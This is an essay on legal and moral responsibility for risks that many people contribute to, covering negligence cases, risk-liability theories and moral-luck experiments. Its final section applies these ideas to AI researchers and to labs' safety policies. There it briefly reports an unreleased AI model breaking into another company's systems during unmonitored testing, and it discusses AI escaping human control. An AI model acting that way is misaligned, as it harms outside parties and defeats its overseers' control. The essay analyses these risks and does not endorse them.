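In all these cases, somebody had become ill. Lord Scott said in *Barker* that a worker who never contracts the disease has no claim for being put at risk of it. The House of Lords considered this point in *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007), whose claimants had pleural plaques, patches of thickened tissue around the lungs. Plaques show that somebody has breathed in asbestos, but they rarely cause symptoms and do not develop into anything worse. The claimants also faced a real risk of serious disease from the asbestos, and many were frightened.

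The claimants in *Rothwell* argued that their plaques, risk of future illness and anxiety together amounted to an injury. The Lords unanimously rejected this, holding that symptomless plaques, the risk and the worry were not damage individually and so were not damage together. In response, the Scottish Parliament passed a law in 2009 that lets people claim for plaques. It treats the plaques as the injury, so a Scottish worker with the same risk but no plaques still has no claim. Steele's *Breach of Duty Causing Harm?* discusses *Barker* and the earlier appeal in *Rothwell* together because both raise the question of what counts as damage in negligence law.

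Robinson would therefore have no claim for damages after a dry winter. There are practical reasons for this rule, whatever one thinks about the shovellers. Geistfeld, in *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability*, considers a one-in-10,000 risk of illness. If everyone exposed to it could sue, 10,000 people might bring claims, and each would receive the same tiny sum whether or not they became ill. Limiting claims to those who become ill would usually leave one claim, with far more money for the person who needs it.

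Geistfeld writes about DES, a drug that pregnant women took and that later injured some of their daughters. The daughters could rarely prove which of some 300 manufacturers had made their mothers' pills. California courts made each manufacturer pay according to its market share, so a firm with a tenth of the market paid a tenth of the damages. Many scholars concluded that the firms were paying for the risk. Geistfeld thinks that a daughter can instead prove that the *group* caused her injury, after which it is fair to divide the damages among its members. This explanation keeps causation in the law, but it doesn't help Robinson, because after a dry winter the group hasn't caused a drowning either.

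### Three ways to pay for a risk

In *Liability and Risk* (1996), David McCarthy removes causation from the foundations of liability. He thinks that people have a right not to be put at risk, and that even the man making toast infringes his neighbour's right. He adds that anyone who infringes a right must, other things being equal, compensate the person who holds it. The initial imposition of risk is therefore central to when one person is liable to another, and for how much.

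This appears to conflict with nearly everything courts do, since courts don't make careless drivers pay the people they miss. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend McCarthy by pointing out that people can be compensated for a risk in more than one way. Under the *Direct Payment rule*, the person who imposed the risk pays its expected cost at once. For a one in ten risk of a $100 loss, that is $10, whether or not the loss occurs. Under the *Natural Lottery rule*, that person pays the full $100, but only if the loss occurs. Under the *Risk Proportionality rule*, payment is also due only if the loss occurs, but everyone who contributed to the risk pays according to their share of it.

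Suppose that two builders are working beside a greenhouse. One has a 6 per cent chance of causing a $100 loss, the other has a 4 per cent chance, and they can't both cause it. The first builder's position is then as follows:

| Rule | Payment if there is no loss | Payment if there is a loss | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Payment | $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Natural Lottery | Nothing | $100 if this builder caused it, otherwise nothing | $6 |
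| Risk Proportionality | Nothing | $60, whoever caused it | $6 |

The average cost is the same under every rule, but the rules require different information. Direct payment requires estimating a small risk every time anyone takes one, while the natural lottery requires only finding out who broke the glass. McCarthy thinks this is a good reason to use the natural lottery in most cases. The natural lottery looks exactly like ordinary negligence law. When nobody can find out who broke the glass, courts can apportion liability by risk, as they did in *Barker*. In *Risk Exposure as Injury* (1990), Gerecke proposed that Canadian courts do the same, so that a defendant with a 30 per cent chance of having caused an injury would pay 30 per cent of the damages.

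Handfield and Pisciotta make the surprising claim that the natural lottery fully compensates people who come to no harm. They say that such people received their compensation in advance, as a guarantee that they would be paid if the harm occurred. McCarthy had already counted such a guarantee as an important form of compensation in his dissertation, *Morality and Risk* (1995). On this view, the law did not neglect Robinson in the dry winter, as long as somebody would have had to pay if the island had flooded.

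But a guarantee is worth little if the people who gave it can't keep it. Mr Patterson had a claim against four employers, but two of them were bankrupt. Mrs Fox's claim was worth nothing under the ordinary rule because she couldn't prove who was liable.

Handfield and Pisciotta add a *Hybrid rule*, under which people pay into a fund for the risks they impose, and only those who are injured receive money from it. Suppose ten people drive cars, and each imposes a 5 per cent risk of a $200 injury on each of the other nine. Each driver owes $10 for each of those nine risks, or $90. Together the drivers owe $900, which equals the average cost of injuries, since the risks add up to an average of 4.5 injuries. In a year with five injuries, the fund would be $100 short.

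Arthur Ripstein objects that theories of this kind can't explain why liability is based on carelessness, or why courts measure damages by the victim's actual loss. Handfield and Pisciotta reply to the first point that one can define imposing a risk so that only careless people do it. The natural lottery answers the second, since it makes the actual loss the right measure of damages. Handfield and Pisciotta concede that the ordinary account, on which tort law makes people repair the harm they wrongly cause, probably describes existing law better, but they offer McCarthy's theory as a standard for reforming it. The theory also requires only that exposure to a risk be a wrong, not that it be a harm.

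### When payment comes too late

The strongest case for paying in advance involves harms that money can't repair. In one example, scientists accidentally expose Jones, a hospital visitor, to radiation that slightly increases her chance of a fatal, incurable cancer. Nobody will know for some time whether she has it. If the court waits and she falls ill, no sum will make up for her death. But before the accident she might have agreed to take the same small risk for a reasonable fee. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest that the scientists should pay her such a fee immediately.

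One can't calculate that fee in the same way as the $10. Jones might accept $5,000 to run a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, but that doesn't mean she would accept $5 million to die. If she wouldn't accept certain death for any sum, there is no price to multiply by one in a thousand. The court has to ask what she would have accepted for the risk itself. Handfield and Pisciotta acknowledge that paying someone after exposing her to a risk may differ from buying her permission beforehand.

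British courts would give Jones nothing while she stayed healthy. That seems hard on her, since under the natural lottery she would get compensation only in the one outcome where it is useless to her.

### Who imposes the risk

All these rules require someone to decide how much risk each person imposed. Handfield and Pisciotta show the difficulty with a hang-glider pilot who plans to land in a field. The landing endangers no one if nobody walks there, but the danger is serious if somebody does. One could say that the pilot imposes the risk on the walker, or that the walker takes it on by entering a field where people land hang-gliders. The physical facts are the same either way, and the answer depends on which activity one treats as the *baseline*, the situation against which one measures extra risk.

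Negligence law uses careful behaviour as its baseline. If everybody is careful, nobody counts as having imposed a risk. If the pilot is careless and the walker isn't, the pilot has imposed all the additional risk, and if both are careless, they share it. This baseline gives workable answers only because judges have already decided what each person owed the other.

Robinson's careful baseline is a lake without the waste, where the risk of this kind of flood is zero, so the fifty-one shovellers together imposed the entire one in ten risk. If a drowning costs £500,000, as Robinson's guardian supposed, they owe £50,000 under the Direct Payment rule, or about £980 each if they split it equally. But if we measure Tom's risk against a baseline in which the other fifty carry on, he has imposed no risk and owes nothing. If each of the others is measured the same way, they owe nothing either, and Robinson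 collects nothing.

So McCarthy's theory alone doesn't refute Tom's excuse. Neither do *McGhee* and *Fairchild*, because each defendant in those cases had materially *increased* the risk. To make Tom pay £980, a court would need something like the sufficient-set account to include him in the group, and a rule for dividing the group's liability among its members.

### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

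A large enough disaster creates Jones's problem for everybody at once. Those who could have sued may be dead, and if they survive, the firm responsible may have only a tiny fraction of what it owes. No insurer could cover a loss above a certain size either. A firm can't pay more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent losses above that amount.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts charge AI developers for uninsurable risks through punitive damages, which are sums added to a victim's compensation. Courts would add them when an AI system has caused a smaller harm, one the developer can afford to pay for, in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. Weil would also make developers liable for such harms without proof of negligence and require them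 to carry insurance.

Suppose that a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected cost of $10 million. It also has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a related accident that does $1 million of damage. To collect the $10 million through the smaller accident, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages, because the accident has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening. The developer's expected liability would then match the expected harm, provided that it could pay $1 billion.

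The scheme resembles the Hybrid rule. The developer pays for a danger to everyone, and the money goes to someone who has actually been injured. The scheme also makes the developer pay for the catastrophic risk even if the catastrophe never happens, which British courts have refused to do to defendants in ordinary negligence cases.

Weil's proposal faces several obstacles in American law. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is a thousand times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007), the same court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case. A judge might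 not accept the reply that Weil wants to price a risk rather than punish harm to those people.

Another problem would remain however the law changed. The developer would owe the charge only if a smaller accident happened first. If a system was likely to fail either harmlessly or catastrophically, with nothing in between, its developer would never face a court before the catastrophe. After a smaller accident, the jury would still have to put a number on an unprecedented disaster. If the estimate in the example were wrong by a factor of ten, the punitive damages would be either $100 million or $10 billion.

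## Blame for a risk and blame for a harm

Tim and Tom were equally careless at their two lakes, but because of a storm, Tim contributed to a death. Many people would blame Tim more, regardless of what the law would make each of them pay.

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, begins with a similar pair. Hal and Peter both drive home drunk from a bar in Massachusetts, and both skid. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine. Peter hits a girl playing in the snow and faces between two and a half and fifteen years in prison. Philosophers call it *moral luck* when how much we blame someone seems to depend on something that person couldn't control. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, describe the puzzle as a clash between the *Control Principle*, that people are morally responsible only for what they control, and the *Difference Intuition*, that Peter is more to blame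 than Hal. If only luck separates the two drivers, we have to reject one of these claims.

### Blame before the storm

The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan reject the Difference Intuition. In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), they argue that how much someone is to blame depends on the risks he believed he was imposing on others and on his reasons for imposing them. On their view, if Tim and Tom both thought they were exposing an islander to a one-in-ten chance of drowning, and both did it to get rid of some soil, they are equally to blame, whatever happens after the soil is in the water.

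Michael Moore takes the other side in *Placing Blame* (1997). He thinks a guilty mind is enough for some blame, but that someone who also causes the harm deserves more. People feel much guiltier when they have killed someone than when they have narrowly missed, and Moore treats such feelings as evidence of what people deserve. He also argues that luck affects far more than results. Tim was lucky or unlucky in his temperament, his upbringing and the position of his garden. If luck in the weather cancels the extra blame for the death, luck in these other things should cancel the rest of the blame, and nobody would be to blame for anything.

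This second argument shows that requiring complete control would be too demanding. But Tim did decide to tip in his load, whatever made him the sort of man who would. The storm came months later, when he had nothing left to decide. One can distinguish between his control over the decision and his lack of control over the storm without claiming that he created his own character.

According to Alexander and Ferzan, people who risk a catastrophe are as much to blame if it never happens as they would be if it did. On Moore's view, they deserve some blame even if it never happens, but they are lucky to avoid the additional blame they would have deserved if it had.

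Both views become harder to apply when many people contribute. Alexander and Ferzan measure blame by the risk a person believed he was imposing, but Tom may have known that fifty others were tipping in their waste. If imposing a risk means increasing it, he believed he was imposing none, and on their view he is not to blame. If it means running a chance of helping to drown Robinson, or helping to create the danger Robinson is in, he believed the relevant probability was one in ten. We have to decide which of these probabilities matters before we can use Tom's beliefs to measure his blame.

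### How much, and for how many things

Michael Zimmerman offers a way to keep part of each side's view. In *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), he distinguishes how much a person is to blame (the *degree* of responsibility) from how many things the person is to blame for (its *scope*). Suppose George shoots at Henry and kills him. Georg shoots at Henrik in the same way, but a passing bird stops the bullet. George is to blame for more things, because he is to blame for a death and Georg isn't, but Zimmerman thinks it doesn't follow that George is more to blame.

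We can add a third shoveller, Tess, to Robinson's lake example. She lives by another lake and, on the same evidence as Tim and Tom, expected fifty others to tip their waste into it. Only thirty did. With Tess's, that made thirty-one loads, too few for any storm to flood the lake's island, so nobody there was in danger.

| Shoveller | What happened | To blame for tipping in the load | To blame for a danger | To blame for a death |
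|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim | Enough loads, and a storm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Enough loads, and no storm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tess | Too few loads | Yes | No | No |

On Zimmerman's view, all three are to blame to the same degree. Similarly, someone who contributes to the risk of a catastrophe that never happens is to blame for one fewer thing, since there is no catastrophe, but may be just as much to blame as if it had happened.

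Tess's case also shows that blaming people for a danger removes luck in the weather but not luck in what other people do. Tom had no more control over the other fifty shovellers than over the storm. Anyone who objects to blaming Tim more than Tom because only the weather separates them has the same reason to object to blaming Tom more than Tess. Moore could accept both differences in blame if helping to endanger someone is a wrong in its own right.

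Zimmerman takes his reasoning further than most people would. Suppose a man would gladly have tipped soil into the lake but has no garden. Only luck prevented him, so Zimmerman's reasoning implies that he is as much to blame as Tom, even if there is nothing he is to blame *for*. One can accept the distinction between degree and scope without going that far, by holding that blame starts with a decision, which this man never made.

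### When people compare the lucky and the unlucky

Moore appeals to what people feel, which psychologists can test. Cushman did so online with 1,120 people, 160 in each of seven conditions. Each person read eight short stories. In one, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Cushman varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she thought the heat would burn it, and whether it did. Some people rated how wrong her behaviour was, and others rated how much blame or punishment she deserved.

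Whether anyone got hurt accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in ratings of wrongness, but 22 per cent for blame and 20 per cent for punishment. What Jenny believed accounted for 62, 50 and 38 per cent respectively. Beliefs mattered most for all three judgements, but the outcome made much more difference to blame and punishment than to wrongness. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reviews later work and also concludes that people rely mainly on mental states to judge how wrong an act is.

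Cushman's participants each saw only one ending to a given story. Kneer and Machery tested whether people still judge the lucky person more leniently when they see both endings. In their story, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. Anna returns to find her son dead in the water, while Beth finds hers still standing where she left him. When 196 Americans each read about one of the mothers, they judged Anna more harshly. But when another 95 read about both, 87 per cent gave the two mothers the same rating for blame and 89 per cent did so for wrongness, though only 64 per cent did so for punishment.

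A story about a toymaker who doesn't test his paint for lead produced similar results. Of 320 people who read both endings, 83 per cent blamed the lucky and unlucky toymakers equally and 55 per cent would punish them equally. Kneer and Machery conclude that there is no real puzzle about blame, because few people have the Difference Intuition when they think about it. They find the results for punishment less troubling, since punishment may also serve purposes such as deterrence.

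But they asked only how blameworthy each mother was *for leaving her son alone*, which both mothers did. They didn't ask whether Anna was also to blame for her son's death. In Zimmerman's terms, they asked about degree and kept the scope fixed. Their results fit his view well, but someone who gave both mothers a six out of seven might still think Anna is also to blame for the death. The story with the unlucky ending also always came first, and seeing two such similar stories side by side may have prompted some people to give consistent ratings.

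Kneer and Machery ran another study, with 566 people, to find out why people judge Anna more harshly than Beth when they read about only one of them. Readers thought that the two mothers had similar knowledge and beliefs. But those who read about Anna put the probability of an accident at 59 per cent on average, compared with 47 per cent for Beth, and agreed more strongly that the mother should have foreseen it. Kneer and Machery attribute this to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think that whatever happened was likely all along.

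Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, replicated the effect in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. One experiment used a story similar to Robinson's lake. Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer, houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. This year she spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. Of the 169 participants, those who read that a flood killed a worker and his two children rated a flood as more likely, and Ms Russel as more negligent and more blameworthy, than the others did. The difference in blame largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' ratings of the flood's likelihood and Ms Russel's negligence. Those ratings explained only about a third of the difference in punishment. Having an expert state how probable the harm had been beforehand reduced the bias most.

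Some of this hindsight may be reasonable, because a flood is evidence that floods were likely. But the absence of a flood is much weaker evidence that floods were unlikely. Suppose that in the autumn, the chance of a storm is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 19 per cent, for an average of 10 per cent. After a storm, we should raise our estimate of what the chance had been to about 18 per cent. After a dry winter, we should lower it only to about 9 per cent. If people in April think that Tom ran hardly any risk, they are probably being too kind to him.

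These findings weaken Moore's argument from ordinary feelings, at least where a mistake about probability explains the feelings. But they can't settle who deserves blame. A person can give both drivers the same rating on a questionnaire and still resent one far more if that driver killed her daughter. Moore could say that this resentment is better evidence than the questionnaire. And if nine people in ten agree that two mothers are equally to blame, they may still be wrong.

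Another of Cushman's experiments shows that popular judgement can be an unreliable guide. A runner named Brown sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival has a deadly allergy to them. In one version, the rival is unharmed. In the other, he dies because the salad also contains hazelnuts, to which he is allergic. Brown does the same thing in both versions and causes no harm in either. Yet 34.5 per cent of the 200 people who read about the death would give him no prison time, compared with 19.5 per cent of the 200 who read that the rival lived. In a repeat with 100 people per version, the figures were 45 and 16 per cent. Perhaps some readers took the question to be whether Brown should go to prison for the death. In any case, neither Moore nor Alexander and Ferzan would say that Brown deserves less because hazelnuts killed his rival.

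These experiments also differ from the case of the shovellers. Nobes et al. (2023) point out that most researchers in this area have varied only intention and outcome, and have overlooked negligence. Cushman's Jenny either thinks she will burn her partner or thinks she won't, so we can learn little from his results about someone who knowingly takes a one-in-ten chance. The mothers, the toymakers and Ms Russel are careless, which is closer to Tom's case, but each creates a danger alone.

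### Not caring enough

On Gunnemyr's proposal for what falls within the scope of blame, someone is blameworthy for an act, an omission or an outcome if and only if their poor quality of will in relation to it was one of its causes. A person's quality of will is roughly how much they care about what matters, such as whether Robinson drowns. Gunnemyr counts a single drive in a petrol car as one of the many causes of climate change, so on his view Tom's act can be a cause even though others also contributed.

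If Tom tips in his load because he doesn't care enough about Robinson, he is to blame for doing so. If a storm comes, Tom is also to blame for Robinson's death. If a danger counts as an outcome, he is to blame for helping to create it, whether or not a storm comes. The man whose ditch drained into a bog cared just as little, but his indifference caused no danger to Robinson, so he is to blame only for what he did.

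This account also covers Nefsky's rescuer, whose body slightly raised the water that drowned the man he was trying to save. He got in because he cared, so he isn't to blame for the death. A shoveller who hates Robinson isn't to blame either if he checked with the water board, was falsely assured that the lake was safe, and would have stopped if the board had warned him. His ill will had nothing to do with what he did.

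Gunnemyr's condition determines what someone is to blame for, but not how much, so it is compatible with either side of the dispute about luck. But it differs from Alexander and Ferzan's view about what a contributor has to know. They think someone who never realises he is creating a risk isn't culpable, however careless he has been. On their view, a neighbour who worried about the island all morning and then tipped in his load is culpable, but a shoveller who never thought about it is blameless. If the shoveller didn't think about the island because he doesn't care who lives there, Gunnemyr can blame him. That seems right, because otherwise people could avoid blame by taking no interest in what their work might do.

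Tom is to blame for a joint danger only if he knows, or would have found out if he had cared, that others are also tipping in their waste and that the total may be dangerous. Knowing what his own load can do isn't enough, because by itself it can do nothing. He doesn't need to know how many others there are.

He must also have been able to keep his waste out of the lake. He controls whether he takes part, but not whether Robinson is in danger. If blame required control over the danger, none of the fifty-one would be to blame. Jubb's *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility* makes this kind of control central to deciding who should pay for a collective harm. Jubb would make contributors pay only if they could have avoided contributing without much sacrifice, if paying wouldn't burden them too severely, and if the prospect of paying wouldn't deter people from reasonable activities.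 In one example, shoppers switch to a new supermarket and the local grocers go out of business. Each shopper contributed to the grocers' ruin, but Jubb doesn't think the shoppers owe them anything special.

Jubb distinguishes having to pay for a harm from being to blame for it. If your dog digs under the fence while you are out and tears up a neighbour's washing, you should pay for the washing even though you did nothing wrong. If you wrongly destroy a hugely expensive art collection, you are to blame, but it may be unreasonable to make you pay for all of it. So it can be fair to make all fifty-one shovellers pay for draining the lake even if some of them had no idea that it was dangerous.

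Blame also depends on how much a person would lose by not contributing to the risk. Suppose a shoveller's cottage will collapse unless he clears the mud behind it today, and he has nowhere else to put it. He shows much less indifference to Robinson than Tom does, though he adds just as much to the danger.

### Dividing the blame

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs report that Zimmerman, in 1985, mocked the idea that people who create a danger together divide the blame, so that each of fifty-one people would get one fifty-first of it. If blame worked this way, wrongdoers could "just invite a few more friends to participate" and easily reduce their own share.

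Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs agree with him that adding superfluous contributors shouldn't reduce anyone's responsibility, but they don't think everyone is fully responsible. They defend the principle, which Bernstein calls *Proportionality*, that other things being equal, a person's responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to how much their acts caused it. Suppose it takes ten units of chemicals to kill the fish in a river. If one company dumps nine units and another dumps one, the first seems more responsible, although the fish would have survived if either had dumped nothing. And a company that dumps all ten units seems more responsible than one of two companies that dump five each.

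This only partly closes Zimmerman's easy way out. Suppose ten pinches of poison are needed to kill a man, and ten people who want him dead agree to put one pinch each in his soup. If each is responsible in proportion to the poison they add, each is only a tenth as responsible as a lone poisoner. With a weaker poison and ninety more people, each would be only a hundredth as responsible, provided every pinch was still needed. This dilution is hard to accept, because each of them chose to bring about the man's death and relied on the others much as a gunman relies on the gun. Barry and Øverland's view seems better here. They hold that each person may be as much to blame as a lone killer when every contribution is needed and everybody knows it.

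Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs could reply that other things aren't equal when people have a plan. This reply is fair and suggests a different explanation of their river cases. A company that dumps nine units out of ten would normally have more reason to expect dead fish than a company that dumps one. If each knew exactly what the other was doing, and that the fish would die only if both went ahead, it is less clear that the smaller polluter deserves less blame.

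The shovellers have no plan and may differ in what they knew, but each is to blame for helping to create a one-in-ten danger of drowning. How much each is to blame depends on what he knew, how little he cared and what he would have had to give up to stay out. This blame doesn't need to be divided among them because, unlike the bill for propping up the hill, it is not a fixed amount. If fifty-one people were each careless with Robinson's life, there was more carelessness than if one person had been.

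We can treat each contributor as wholly to blame without treating each as harshly as a lone culprit. A man who builds a dam alone, knowing that it gives Robinson a one-in-ten chance of drowning, could have kept Robinson safe by stopping. Tom couldn't have, and he may say that he should therefore be treated less harshly.

### "Somebody else would have done it"

People often say this in their own defence. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) tested how the thought affects what people do. In the main experiment, participants chose between receiving €10 and saving healthy young mice from being gassed. They had watched a video of how the mice would die, and their choices had real consequences.

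In one condition, 124 people each decided alone about one mouse, and 46.0 per cent took the money. In the other, 128 people decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others were choosing. If even one member of a group took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. In this condition 58.6 per cent took the money, and the mice died in every group. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04).

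Falk and colleagues also asked the people in groups how likely they thought it was that all seven others would refuse the money, in which case their own choice would decide whether the mice lived. The less likely people thought this was, the more often they took the money themselves. The researchers then ran a version in which keeping the money destroyed a donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the 121 people who decided alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money, compared with 58.3 per cent of the 120 who decided in groups. After learning that the donation was lost, the groups played a surprise second round, and the share who kept the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points. That share hardly changed among people deciding alone.

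So people do act on the thought that others will do the damage anyway. They also help make it true, since each person who takes the money for this reason makes it less likely that anyone else's refusal will save the mice. At least two people in every charity group chose the money in the first round, so none of the 120 people could have saved a donation by choosing differently.

The excuse may still be a bad one. Andrew Fastow, the former finance chief of Enron, whom Falk and colleagues quote, said that the company would have found another finance chief if he had refused to go along with its fraud. He added that this "doesn't excuse it", and compared it to murdering someone because another person would otherwise have done so.

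Fastow seems right that the excuse doesn't remove blame. If it did, two assassins who fired at the same victim would both be blameless, as long as each knew about the other. But it can reduce blame for some people. Suppose Tom and another shoveller both dump their soil in the lake, and both say that the other fifty loads were enough to put Robinson in danger. Tom acted for that reason, and would have taken his soil to the tip, at some trouble to himself, if that would have made Robinson safe. The other man would have dumped his soil even if his load alone had put Robinson in danger, so the other loads weren't his reason, and he cares less about Robinson than Tom does.

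Falk and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how many people are like Tom. The difference between the two mouse conditions suggests that at least an eighth of the participants took the money only because they were in a group. The true share may be much higher, because the groups had eight mice at stake instead of one. The researchers estimate from people's choices and beliefs that only 8.9 per cent would have let eight mice die for €10 if they had been deciding alone. If so, about half of the participants took the money in a group but would have refused it alone. This estimate depends on assumptions about how reluctance to kill varies between people, and it assumes that this reluctance is unrelated to how decisive they expected to be.

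Many people who rely on the excuse don't know that it is true. Half of the people in the mouse groups put the chance that their choice would be decisive at 10 per cent or more. Anyone who put it above one in eight should have expected refusing to save more than one mouse on average, more than someone deciding alone could save, and so can't say that refusing was pointless. Similarly, if Tom only suspects that forty others will tip in their soil, he risks making the difference to Robinson's safety, and he is to blame for taking that risk as well as for taking part.

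If he does know that the others are enough, the excuse changes what he is to blame for. He isn't to blame for failing to keep Robinson safe, because he couldn't have done it. He is still to blame for helping to create the danger, at least if helping to create a danger is wrong even when it makes no difference. Neither the excuse nor any account of blame settles whether it is wrong, since blaming someone for an act assumes that the act was wrong.

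A related defence is that a replacement would have been worse. In 2016, when members of parliament wanted Britain to stop selling arms to Saudi Arabia, Boris Johnson replied that other Western countries would happily take over the trade with fewer scruples. Someone who gives this defence is claiming that his taking part makes things better. If that is true, and he has good evidence for it, it may justify taking part. But people easily believe this about themselves, and Falk and colleagues suspect that such arguments are often mere excuses. Someone who relies on this defence should be able to say what he does more carefully than his replacement would, and should stop taking part if he finds that he isn't taking that extra care.

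The mice in the experiment were surplus animals from laboratories, which would otherwise have gassed them all. Participants learned this only afterwards. Those who had taken the money could then say that their mice would have died anyway, but that can't have been a reason for their choice.

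## AI researchers and the probability of an AI catastrophe

*Capabilities researchers* at the laboratories that build the most advanced AI systems work to make those systems more powerful. Suppose one of them, Ruth, has found a cheaper way to train AI models, and her laboratory now uses it in everything it builds. She thinks a future system might escape human control and kill everyone. She could ask whether her work changes the probability of this catastrophe, whether it might become part of its cause, and whether it is a necessary part of what makes the risk as high as it already is.

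### One researcher and three laboratories

Suppose three laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The joint risk is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent. Ruth is one of a thousand researchers at her laboratory, and each accounts for an equal part of its 10 per cent, so without her the laboratory's risk would be 9.99 per cent. Her marginal contribution to the joint risk is then 0.0081 of a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, even this small increase amounts to about 650,000 deaths on average.

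Ruth's marginal risk may not be zero even if the laboratory would replace her with someone just as good. If the replacement comes from a rival laboratory, the rival is then a researcher short, so Ruth's leaving still lowers the joint risk unless somebody eventually moves into the field from outside.

The chance that her work helps cause a catastrophe depends on who uses it. If only her own laboratory does, the chance is at most 10 per cent. It may be lower, because her laboratory could cause a catastrophe in which her method played no part. If she publishes the method and the other two laboratories adopt it, the maximum rises to 27.1 per cent.

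Her work is also a necessary part of the present risk, which is as high as 27.1 per cent only because of the work researchers at all three laboratories have done. Her possible replacement has done none of that work, so he, like the substitute mining teams, doesn't take her place among the conditions that actually produce the risk.

But the laboratories may not be independent sources of danger, since they use similar technology. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance that today's training methods have a hidden flaw that would make any sufficiently advanced system uncontrollable. All three laboratories are on course to build such a system, and any six hundred researchers at Ruth's laboratory could build one without the rest. Closing her laboratory would then leave the risk at 10 per cent, so her marginal risk is zero even if nobody replaces her. If the first laboratory to finish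 causes the catastrophe, and each is equally likely to be first, the chance that her work becomes part of the cause is at most 3.3 per cent. But she and any 599 colleagues are enough to create a 10 per cent risk, so she is still a NESS condition of that risk.

| Case | Joint risk | Ruth's marginal risk | Chance that her work becomes part of the cause | Is she a NESS condition of the joint risk? |
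|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent dangers, no replacement | 27.1% | 0.0081 points | Up to 10% | Yes |
| Independent dangers, equal replacement from outside the field | 27.1% | 0 | Up to 10% | Yes |
| A shared flaw, and one laboratory is enough | 10% | 0 | Up to 3.3% | Yes |

The danger might also come from competition. Suppose a laboratory working alone would take the time to make its systems safe, but any two would rush each other. Closing Ruth's laboratory would then remove the whole danger if there were only one other, but none of it if there were two others, because those two would still race.

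The real danger is probably a mixture of individual companies' mistakes and flaws in the methods they all use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Closing OpenAI would have prevented that mistake, which was its own, but closing one company would not remove a flaw in shared methods.

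### How companies count one another's risks

Companies also use *marginal-risk reasoning*, which means judging an AI system by how much it adds to the danger from other developers' systems. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, manages catastrophic risks. The version that took effect on 8 July allows for "marginal risk analysis", which takes into account "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

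Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The person who led the rewrite acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had let people think it was binding itself to pause. The post also notes that earlier versions had always allowed for changes if other developers didn't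 make similar commitments.

The new policy limits how Anthropic can use the argument. The company promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

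Anthropic also promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained those risks, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies when several companies are about equally advanced and one of them is careless. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but it has not promised to.

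OpenAI has a similar provision. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach. It announced a rewrite in August. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that the company was still working on a framework for its new practices in late September.

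If every company adopted a provision like this, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their standards. A second company could cite the first to justify loosening its own, and a third could cite both.

Anthropic's definition depends heavily on the word "unavoidably". Anthropic can't avoid the risks from other companies' systems by acting alone, just as Tom can't keep the other fifty loads out of the lake. But the companies could avoid many of those risks by acting together, and they know it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for the leading laboratories to act collectively, and for governments to intervene, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities.

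### Three developers at 80 per cent

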